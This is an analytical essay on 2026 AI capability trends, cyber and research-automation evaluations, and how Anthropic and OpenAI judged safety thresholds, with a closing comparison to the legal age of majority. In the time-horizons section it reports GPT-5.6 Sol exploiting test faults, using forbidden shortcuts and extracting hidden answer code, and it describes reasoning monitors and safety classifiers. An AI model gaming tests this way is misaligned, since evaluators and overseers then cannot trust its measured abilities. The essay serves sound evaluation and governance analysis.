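|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Most of this spread comes from differences in the time between the releases being compared. Suppose capability normally rises by 15 points a year and a new model scores 6 points above the trend line. Measured from a model on the line released two months earlier, the gain is 8.5 points in two months, or 51 a year, which is 3.4 times the normal rate. Measured from a model on the line released six months earlier, the same new model's gain is 13.5 points in six months, or 27 a year, which is 1.8 times the normal rate.

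Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough to place the model accurately. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, an improvement from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.01 units of capability on the stitched scale, while an improvement from 97% to 98% corresponds to 0.10. A few faulty questions can therefore move the estimate about ten times as much near the top of a test as in the middle.

Mythos Preview may have begun a faster trend, or it may have been a single step up, after which progress continued at the old pace. One model after the bend is not enough to tell which. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above the old trend, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. By then Anthropic estimated the slope of the old trend at 13.6 points a year, so Opus 4.7 was about one month ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview about five months.

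Opus 4.7 provides limited evidence of a return to the old trend because it scored below Mythos, which belongs to a more capable tier, and so could not show how fast the best models were improving. It does show that whatever produced Mythos's gain had not yet spread to Anthropic's other models. If Mythos is simply bigger, we would expect a single step up in capability. Anthropic credited the gain to human research rather than AI, and for that reason held that it had not crossed its threshold for automated research.

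Claude Mythos 5 provided a better comparison in June. If the slope of 67.4 points a year had continued, two months would have added about 11 points, a gain that would have taken nearly nine months at the earlier rate. But in cybersecurity, Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. That result is more consistent with a one-time jump than with a fourfold acceleration, though a comparison in one subject can't establish what happened to capability overall.

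### The jump in cybersecurity

Anthropic said Mythos Preview was a leap both in finding software flaws and in building exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two claims separately.

There was fairly clear evidence that two models were ahead of the trend in exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, which had followed a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests, so those tests could not show a difference between them, but the gap was large on newer and harder tests.

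The evidence on finding flaws is mixed. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, so the increase may reflect how hard people were looking. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

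An attacker needs both of these skills, so they are about as closely related as any in the subject. If one jumped and the other may not have, a company has little reason to assume that unrelated skills will jump together.

The public record also includes a rare comparison of two versions of one model, Mythos Preview, both tested by outsiders. The earlier version was close to GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran both on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to overcome. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the earlier version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. The later version also overcame a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

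With only ten attempts per version, a gap at least as wide as 3 against 6 would turn up more than a third of the time even if the two versions were equally good at the company network. The intermediate results are still informative. A model that succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10 can do the task, but not reliably, and a single yes or no for each model would not have shown this.

AISI also counted the steps each model completed, and by that measure progress looks much more gradual. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Performance kept improving as the budget increased to 100 million tokens, and the best single attempt in that period reached step 22. Counting only complete successes would have shown no progress for a year and a half, then a sudden jump in April.

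### Time horizons

Counting steps works for a single task, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a similar measure for many software tasks. It times skilled people on each task, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and estimates the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's 50% time horizon.

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially. METR's 2025 analysis found that they had been doubling about every seven months, and possibly every four months from 2024. Later estimates of the recent doubling time are closer to three months. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026.

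The exponential growth in time horizons and the straight line on the stitched capability scale are much the same trend in different units. Ho and colleagues found that each additional 0.19 units of capability goes with a doubling of the time horizon, and that capability predicts the logarithm of the horizon well (R² = 0.85). By this conversion, the slopes before and after the April 2024 bend correspond to doubling times of about six and a half months and a little over three months. These agree well with METR's figures, but they are not independent confirmation because many of the same AI models are in both datasets.

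The conversion also shows how much the units affect whether progress looks abrupt. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4 on the stitched scale, which corresponds to a rise in time horizon from about four minutes to three hours.

Single benchmarks predicted time horizons less well, with a median R² of 0.62. SWE-bench Verified predicted them worse than guessing the average would have, even though both it and METR's tasks test software work. Some of these comparisons involved very few models, so the individual figures are unreliable. Still, they are another reason not to assume that two tests of "coding" measure the same thing.

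An exponential is not the only curve that fits such data. An S-curve, which rises ever faster until its midpoint and then levels off, looks almost the same at first. Suppose a horizon starts at 1 hour and either doubles in every period or follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours:

| Period | Doubling | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 |
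| 5 | 32 | 24.4 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 |

Real estimates are too uncertain for anyone to tell the two apart before about the fifth period, so an analyst who fits an S-curve too early can put the ceiling almost anywhere.

Growth on a standard S-curve starts to slow at half the ceiling, so a horizon past that midpoint can never double again. If progress had already been slowing when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, with a horizon of about three hours, the horizon could not have gone beyond six hours. Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours only six months later, which is two doublings and in line with the faster trend. An S-curve with a much higher ceiling remains possible, but the results of 2026 give no sign that progress has begun to slow.

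An S-curve alone would not be evidence of a stage either. It has the fast rise and the plateau, but the other four properties would still need to hold. If each new training method produced its own S-curve, the combined trend could even look like a fairly steady exponential, just as many separate jumps in skill can average out to a smooth decline in loss.

Time horizons have become harder to measure as models have improved. METR (2026) began to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon before its release, but the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. Sol exploited faults in the tests or used forbidden shortcuts more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

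Suppose a model completes 70 of 100 long tasks but cheats on 25 of those 70. Its success rate is 70% if evaluators count cheating as success, 45% if they count it as failure, and 60% if they drop the 25 tasks. The model's 50% time horizon would be longer than these tasks under the first and third rules and shorter under the second, even though its behavior was the same. METR also thinks the evaluators' instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

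When a model can do nearly every task in the collection, the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, so its estimated position depends more on the shape of the fitted curve than on the model's results. The tasks also have clear goals that evaluators can score, unlike much real work, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that an AI model can do just any 12 hours of a programmer's work.

### From never to always

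The sharpest contrast between successive models comes from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it contains no weakness planted for models to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether models can find a way through a network whose security design experts had reviewed. The builders spent five months on it and expected it to remain difficult for some time.

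As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports, both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
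| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

This looks like a real boundary, and luck can't explain it, because eleven successes in eleven runs are hard to reconcile with a true success rate much below 76%. But the verdicts don't show how far Sol got before it failed. Without a step count like the one for The Last Ones, several quite different histories could have produced the same verdicts.

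Progress may have been steady, and a limit on time or tokens may have made it look like a jump. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, though both have perfect records. If GPT-6 Astra was three times as fast as Sol would have been, Sol would have needed about 128 hours and would have failed under any shorter limit. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI accepts that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

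Reliability on smaller tasks could have the same effect. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares Sol and GPT-6 Astra on narrower challenges. Sol's average success rate was 94% in simulated network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra's was 100% in both. By the arithmetic of the 50-step task, an attack that needed 20 independent successes at 85% each would work only about 4% of the time, so modest gains on each step could greatly raise the success rate of the whole attack. But an average of 85% may also mean that Sol always solves most challenges and never solves the rest.

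Scores on the third skill Irregular measured, avoiding detection, hardly changed, from 51% for Sol to 52% for GPT-6 Astra. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team of defenders watching and responding, so success there depended little on this skill. Against active defenders, the two models might have differed much less. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

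The best evidence for a difference in kind is AISI's description of how the Astra models worked. They did "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses, testing them, and building or repairing their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its networks before. If Sol only applied known techniques, then it and the Astra models would differ in method, as the seven- and twelve-year-olds did with the balance beam.

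However, AISI changed two things at once. Zero Energy has no planted weakness, so it requires original research that the earlier networks did not, and it is also better defended. Researchers could separate the two by planting a weakness in Zero Energy and testing Sol again. If Sol then succeeded, the ability it lacked would be finding its own route, but if it still failed, the defences would be the more likely obstacle. They could also check whether Sol's failed attempts contain a less skilled version of the same experimenting, which would suggest a difference of degree.

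AISI gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. Thesis9 explains that they had no login details but started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. This makes the Astra models' success less impressive and Sol's failure more so, because Sol failed despite the extra access. AISI also tested all three models with their safeguards against misuse switched off, which is appropriate for measuring ability but is weak evidence of what members of the public could do with them.

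Sol is OpenAI's cheaper line and Astra its more capable one, so the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reflects both a few months of progress and a difference between product lines. Comparing Opus with Mythos raises the same problem. A company that tested its cheaper line in July and its more capable one in November would see a jump even if neither line had improved.

The next version of Zero Energy will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. A model could then fail from outside but pass from inside, which would give AISI at least one result between never passing and always passing.

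## How companies have decided whether a threshold was crossed

A run on Zero Energy either succeeds or fails. Safety frameworks depend on broader questions, such as whether a model could guide a novice through building a weapon, and people at the company have to infer the answer from test results. Anthropic has tried to do this for biological weapons and automated AI research, and OpenAI has tried for cyberattacks. There are fairly detailed public records of all three attempts.

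### Biology at Anthropic

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Its staff had concluded that they could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, so they acted as if the models had crossed the threshold, although they had not established that the models could give such people serious help. The main protection was a set of classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

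Nine months later, when Anthropic announced its rewritten policy on 24 February 2026, it still did not know whether the precaution had been necessary. It described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, which left it without a strong argument that the risk was low but did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported an extensive trial in a wet lab, where people work with real biological materials, but those results were ambiguous too.

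Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. If people do much better at laboratory work with last spring's model than without it, this year's stronger model is presumably dangerous as well, though the company learns this rather late. If last spring's model made no difference, the company has learned little about the new one and can rarely rule out that it is dangerous.

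Anthropic had hoped that reaching one of its thresholds would be an important moment for the whole industry as well as a trigger for its own safeguards. It wanted to show other companies and governments its evidence and press them to act. Doubt about whether a model was safe was enough reason for Anthropic to put classifiers on its own products, but it was a much weaker argument for restricting other companies' products.

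In the February rewrite, Anthropic separated the measures it plans to take regardless of what other companies do from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. It attributed the change to the ambiguity, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of meeting the higher safety levels alone. It cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. In the policy itself, Anthropic also says it wants to prepare for a situation in which responsible developers could no longer do safety research, though it accepts that this has not yet happened.

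The new policy relies more on public disclosure. Anthropic publishes safety goals in a "roadmap" and grades its own progress, but does not treat the goals as hard commitments. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances.

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy after arguing for it for about a year. He wrote the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments before joining the company. He thinks the old policy worked well where its demands were achievable. Making models hard to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, takes cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he believes the ASL-3 requirement secured it.

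Staff generally understood the next level to require protecting the model's weights from state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, or nearly pausing it, perhaps for years. He expected that a company pausing alone, with no compelling evidence of danger to point to, would seem to be raising a false alarm. He also felt that the approaching requirement was distorting Anthropic's assessment of risk.

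Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". Such a line would have to come early enough to stop companies from imposing serious risks, but late enough that people could use the evidence to win support for action worldwide. In biology, at least, Anthropic found a wide range of uncertainty instead of the line it had expected.

Many outside observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Some said that safety promises from AI companies were now worthless, and others asked why any competitor should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Critics also found the rewrite hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's earlier writing, in which he had supported such policies partly because people who disagree about the risks could still agree on a conditional pause. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy and had said it might do so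 if competitors made no similar commitments. But he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

The zone of ambiguity explains why the thresholds did not persuade governments. It explains less well why Anthropic loosened its own promises, because the company had acted in May 2025 without resolving the ambiguity. The main change at the next level was the burden on the company, and the critics have a fair complaint about this. But Karnofsky's worry about distortion is also serious. If crossing a threshold would halt the company's main work for years, everyone who interprets the tests has a reason to find that the model has not crossed it.

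Even the practical safeguards were hard to keep working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a cybersecurity blog, notes that Anthropic belatedly discovered an eleven-month gap in a classifier. The company then raised its estimate of the past risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons.

### Automated AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic's public position on its threshold for automated research changed several times during 2026:

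| Date | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | System card for Claude Mythos Preview | Not crossed |
| July | Responsible Scaling Policy | Threshold reworded |
| 14 August | Risk Report | Research much faster with AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 2 November | First amendment to the prospectus | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
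| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Met, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. The company's own estimates of the speed-up ranged from just under the doubling that the threshold requires to well over it. Anthropic credited the gains to people rather than AI, and so judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. Outsiders can hardly check this attribution, because they would need to know who came up with which idea inside the company.

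Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general release but said its policy had not required this. Some readers took the statement as proof that the policy had failed to catch a dangerous model. Others thought the policy just didn't address that kind of danger, which is plausible because the model's most worrying skills were in cybersecurity and none of the four thresholds in the July policy concerns cyberattacks. On either reading, one of the sharpest jumps in capability in the public record led Anthropic to restrict a release without any threshold being involved.

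In May, METR examined the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report that its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. The reviewers had also seen unpublished evidence. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report and issued an updated review that anticipated the changes. The claim may still be true, but the public had been relying on it for about three months without adequate support.

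According to Zinner, the July wording requires the current pace of progress to be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. The choice of baseline can determine whether the threshold has been crossed. On the stitched benchmark scale, capability rose by about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Progress had roughly doubled by the end of 2024 if the baseline is the earlier rate, but it would have to reach about 1.4 units a year if the baseline is the later one. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up in 2025. If so, that faster period would be part of the baseline, and the threshold would be harder to reach.

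By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had "saturated", meaning its models scored too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish between them. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems. The public Risk Report put the resulting acceleration at less than twofold.

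The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

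In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace of progress turns a 9-fold yearly gain into an 81-fold one. At 1.97 times the normal pace, the gain would be 9^1.97, or about 76-fold. No existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish a 76-fold gain from an 81-fold one.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

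On the same day, METR published a broader assessment, for which Anthropic had provided data on training, computing power and unreleased models and had let METR interview staff. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its expectations are unlikely to explain the finding.

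METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing it might therefore not have ended the disagreement.

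Ajeya Cotra (2026) read the public version and the policy and concluded, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project, and was giving a personal opinion without having seen the redacted parts.

### A jump or a faster pace?

Some of the disagreement is about the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, and including the recent ones raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The forum user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

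The mixture of a one-time jump and a faster trend matters because the threshold concerns a lasting change of pace. Suppose capability used to rise by 15 points a year. If it jumps by 5 points once and then rises 1.63 times as fast as before, the first year's gain is about 29.5 points, nearly double the old rate. The second year's gain, with no new jump, is only about 24.5. An evaluator who fits one straight line to the first year will report that the company is about to cross the threshold, while one who separates the jump from the slope will report that it is some way off.

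Anthropic's threshold is a line set by convention, but applying it correctly may require knowing whether there was a real jump, and a handful of models is too few to establish that.

### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic reported its last threshold decision of the year in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for a planned sale of shares. It filed the prospectus on 26 October and amended it twice, and Zinner compared the three versions. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later it added that this had happened in the past. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

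The day before, Anthropic had written in the Mythos 5.2 system card that the model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the threshold can be met in two ways. One is for a model to become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the card says Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to doing. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" the pace of progress across its models to double.

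Companies have good reason to count expectations, because a benchmark can show that progress has sped up only after the research behind the new models is finished. A company that waits for clear results will always act late. But outsiders have little to check when a decision rests on expectations. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts were among the material that METR could not discuss.

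Even people who follow these thresholds closely may be unsure how to interpret the announcement. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, estimated how likely Anthropic was to formally determine by May 2027 that a model had crossed a next-tier threshold. It treated the November filing as a strong precursor that did not settle the question by itself.

The immediate effects were modest. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would report further. For this threshold, it plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination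 in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

### Cybersecurity at OpenAI

OpenAI decided about Astra much faster. Over a few days in early August 2026, internal tests showed large gains in cybersecurity and in autonomous coding. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded from these results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It told the public the next day.

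OpenAI paused only the internal activities on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated testing environments, limits on network access and better protection of the weights. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and alert security staff, who can interrupt a dangerous action. OpenAI planned to bring in government agencies and selected safety organisations to run further tests.

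On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI had announced most of the new controls while it was still unsure, so this conclusion can have done little to bring them about. Anthropic had also adopted its biology safeguards while it was unsure whether its model had crossed a threshold. Both companies took precautions because they no longer had a convincing argument that their models were safe.

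The outside evidence on Astra was strong but did not exactly match OpenAI's definition of Critical. Astra had perfect scores on two of the three skills that Irregular measured, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets, and both routes to Critical include the word "hardened". A strict reader could have waited for such a success, but OpenAI's framework allows a holistic judgement. AISI's later results on Zero Energy make the decision look reasonable.

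### Why the cyber verdict came sooner

Evaluators can test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by having it attack a simulated network. The test is similar to a real attack, although the simulation may lack the defenders that a real attacker would face. One complete success is enough to show that the model has the ability. Evaluators can't run the corresponding experiment in biology, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

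Anthropic's research threshold is hard to assess for a different reason. To measure how much AI has sped up research, evaluators need to know how fast the company would have advanced without AI, which they can't observe. They can interview researchers or compare the trend with earlier years, but the company also gained better methods, more staff and more computing power over the same period, and these could have sped up research too.

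Saturated tests make all of this harder. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that a model can guide a novice to a weapon, and a model with that ability passes a biology quiz 99% of the time. If models without the ability pass only 10% of the time, the quiz is very useful, because a pass raises the chance to about 71% and a fail lowers it to about 0.3%. If general knowledge then improves until models without the ability pass 90% of the time, almost every model passes, and a pass raises the chance only to about 22%.

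When test results no longer change anyone's mind, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Saturated tests lead to stricter safeguards if a developer must show that a model is safe, but to no action if a government must show that it is dangerous. Anthropic applied the first rule to itself in May 2025 and found over the following months that others outside the company were applying the second.

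Cybersecurity tests also saturate, but evaluators have been able to replace them, as AISI did with Zero Energy. A harder biology test has to come closer to real weapons work, and a harder research test has to resemble months of open-ended work by a whole team. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

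Companies' judgements may also have been influenced by what a positive verdict would require of them. OpenAI could call Astra Critical and still release it within days because it thought its protections were adequate. In early 2026, the protections for Anthropic's next safety level did not exist and might have taken years to build. The firmest verdict came from OpenAI, which already had a way to comply, but three cases are too few to show how much this influenced anyone's judgement.

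### Rewording a threshold near the line

Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for voluntarily disclosing alarming information in its August Risk Report. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz also expects companies to modify thresholds once their models have technically crossed them, and thinks they should honour the original thresholds anyway. An if-then commitment is useful because the company makes it before knowing how hard it will be to keep, so outsiders learn little from the promise if the company can change the condition later.

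Companies can reasonably answer that they wrote the thresholds before anyone had seen the abilities in question. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic changed its research threshold so that steady or slowing progress could not meet it. A company whose AI tools merely keep progress from slowing isn't obviously in the self-reinforcing loop that the threshold is meant to detect.

The change also made the threshold harder to meet at a time when Anthropic was close to it, so the company had a conflict of interest even if its reasons were good. Outsiders could judge such changes better if the company applied both the old and new wording to its current models and published the results. If the results matched, the change would be harmless for now. If a model crossed the threshold only under the old wording, the company would have to explain why that was a false alarm.

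About four months after rewording the threshold, Anthropic announced that it had met the new version. This counts somewhat in its favour, because the change did not put the threshold out of reach for long. OpenAI kept its definition of Critical throughout Astra's case, but it had less need to change a definition with terms as loose as "many" and "hardened".

A company can also keep a threshold but weaken the measures attached to it, as Anthropic did in its February rewrite. As Karnofsky describes the earlier policy, full automation of AI research would have called for protection against state-backed thieves. When Anthropic met its research threshold in November, it had a list of plans and intended to think about the implications. Karnofsky might reply that the company could admit to meeting the threshold because less was at stake, which gave its staff less reason to interpret the evidence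 in the company's favour. Both accounts fit the record, and people who want to know whether a commitment still binds need to compare the promised measures in each version as closely as the definitions.

### Verdicts and real boundaries

None of these verdicts shows that an ability jumped or changed in kind. "We cannot rule it out" describes what evaluators know about a model. They could become unable to rule out an ability because the model had improved, or because they had finally tried a harder test. Astra's status changed between 7 August and 1 September, and it would have changed in the same way if the model had stayed the same while OpenAI finished its tests.

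The dates are no better as evidence. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the research threshold by 15 July, Cotra thought on 6 November that it already had, and Anthropic announced it on 10 November. Monthly checks could misdate a baby's new skill by weeks or months, even with an agreed definition of the skill. Part of the spread in dates for Anthropic's threshold comes from different ideas of what counts as a doubling. A verdict based on models that do not exist yet also cannot show when a model's abilities changed.

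To look for a real boundary, researchers would need to measure the same model repeatedly as it trained. Anthropic has such data, but the public has seen little of it. In METR's graph, two unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay takes each pair to be two versions of the same underlying model. The models in each pair differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

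## Whether a governance threshold needs a real boundary

One could argue that thresholds with no real boundary behind them are unfit for their purpose:

1. If an ability grows smoothly, a model just above the line is almost the same as a model just below it, so the line is arbitrary.
2. An arbitrary line is easy to dispute, because no fact about a model settles which side it belongs on.
3. It is also easy to move, because nobody can show that the new position is wrong.
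4. So a threshold needs a real boundary behind it if it is to hold when a company would rather not comply.

The opposing argument is that lawmakers often set limits on things that vary continuously, such as speed, drivers' blood alcohol and voters' age. These limits work tolerably well, so AI thresholds could too. But this follows only if AI thresholds share whatever makes the legal limits work. The age of majority is a good test because psychologists have measured how people change on either side of it.

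### The line at 18

In *Less Guilty by Reason of Adolescence* (2003), the psychologist Laurence Steinberg and the legal scholar Elizabeth Scott argued that courts should hold adolescents less responsible than adults for their crimes, because adolescents make worse decisions, find it harder to resist pressure from others, and have characters that are still forming. The majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) cited their article and abolished the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. In 1989 the Court had let states execute people for crimes committed at 16 or 17.

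In Roper v. Simmons, the U.S. Supreme Court drew the line for death penalty eligibility at 18 because that is "the point where society draws the line for many purposes". The Court conceded that this line was open to the usual objections to categorical rules. It accepted that people do not become mature on their eighteenth birthday, and that some under 18 are more mature than some adults will ever be.

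The American Psychological Association supported the ban on juvenile executions by stressing how immature adolescents are. In an earlier case about abortion, it had argued that adolescents could decide as competently as adults, and critics accused it of contradicting itself. In 2009 Steinberg and four colleagues published evidence that both positions could be right, because reasoning matures earlier than self-restraint. An adolescent considering an abortion usually has time to think and ask for advice, while one who commits a crime may be acting on impulse with friends watching.

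Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, repeated the study with more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. They measured reasoning with memory tests and a count of the words people could produce in a minute. They measured self-restraint with a questionnaire about resisting peer pressure and tasks that showed, for example, whether people would take less money to get it sooner and how long they thought before their first move in a puzzle.

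Reasoning scores rose steeply until about 16 and then changed little. Self-restraint rose in a straight line across the whole age range, with no break at 18. Age was a poor guide to a person's self-restraint, since the fitted trend accounted for only about 9% of the variation.

The plateau in reasoning appeared in every country except Jordan, but the relation between age and self-restraint varied much more. Self-restraint rose through the teens and levelled off in the twenties in the United States, declined after the mid-twenties in Colombia, and had no significant relation to age in Jordan and Kenya. Because the study compared age groups, some of these patterns may reflect differences between generations.

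Neither curve has a real boundary at 18. The plateau in reasoning gives lawmakers a reason to choose 16 for some purposes, because waiting longer would gain them little. The shape of a curve can therefore justify a line even if the curve never jumps. The self-restraint curve has no such landmark, so lawmakers have to decide how much self-restraint is enough.

### A dispute about the tests

Even the plateau may result from the choice of tests. In *Narrow Assessments Misrepresent Development and Misguide Policy*, a critique of the 2009 study, Fischer, Stein and Heikkinen (2009) argued that the study's tests captured only part of each line of development and so produced misleading age patterns. If a reasoning test is too easy for most 16-year-olds, scores will stop rising at 16 even if reasoning keeps improving. Fischer and his colleagues thought that different tests could reverse the result,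 so that self-restraint seemed to mature first.

The 11-country study answers only part of this objection. Its results make it unlikely that only Americans show the gap between reasoning and self-restraint, but Icenogle and colleagues reused some of the same tasks, so any fault in those tasks would carry over. The word-production test has no maximum score, so if scores on that test alone also level off at age 16, the plateau is not just the result of people reaching the top score. AI evaluators face the same difficulty when a saturated benchmark makes progress seem to stop.

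If Fischer and his colleagues are right and reasoning keeps improving until 25, governments would have less reason to set an age limit at 16, but they could still set one, and the limit at 18 would work as it does now. Evidence about development can strengthen or weaken the case for a particular limit, but it doesn't determine whether people can apply that limit.

### Different lines for different decisions

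Icenogle and colleagues recommend two legal age boundaries. One, perhaps at 16, would be for decisions people can make calmly and without pressure, and the other, at 18 or later, for situations where emotion or other people are likely to impair their judgement. They think developmental science should inform the law but not dictate where the lines go. In *Should the Science of Adolescent Brain Development Inform Public Policy?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Steinberg recounts that journalists have asked him whether the science justifies raising the driving age, keeping 18-year-olds out of the military, or banning 16-year-old lifeguards. One measure of maturity is unlikely to be enough to answer all three questions, because a driver, a soldier and a lifeguard need different abilities and can do different kinds of damage.

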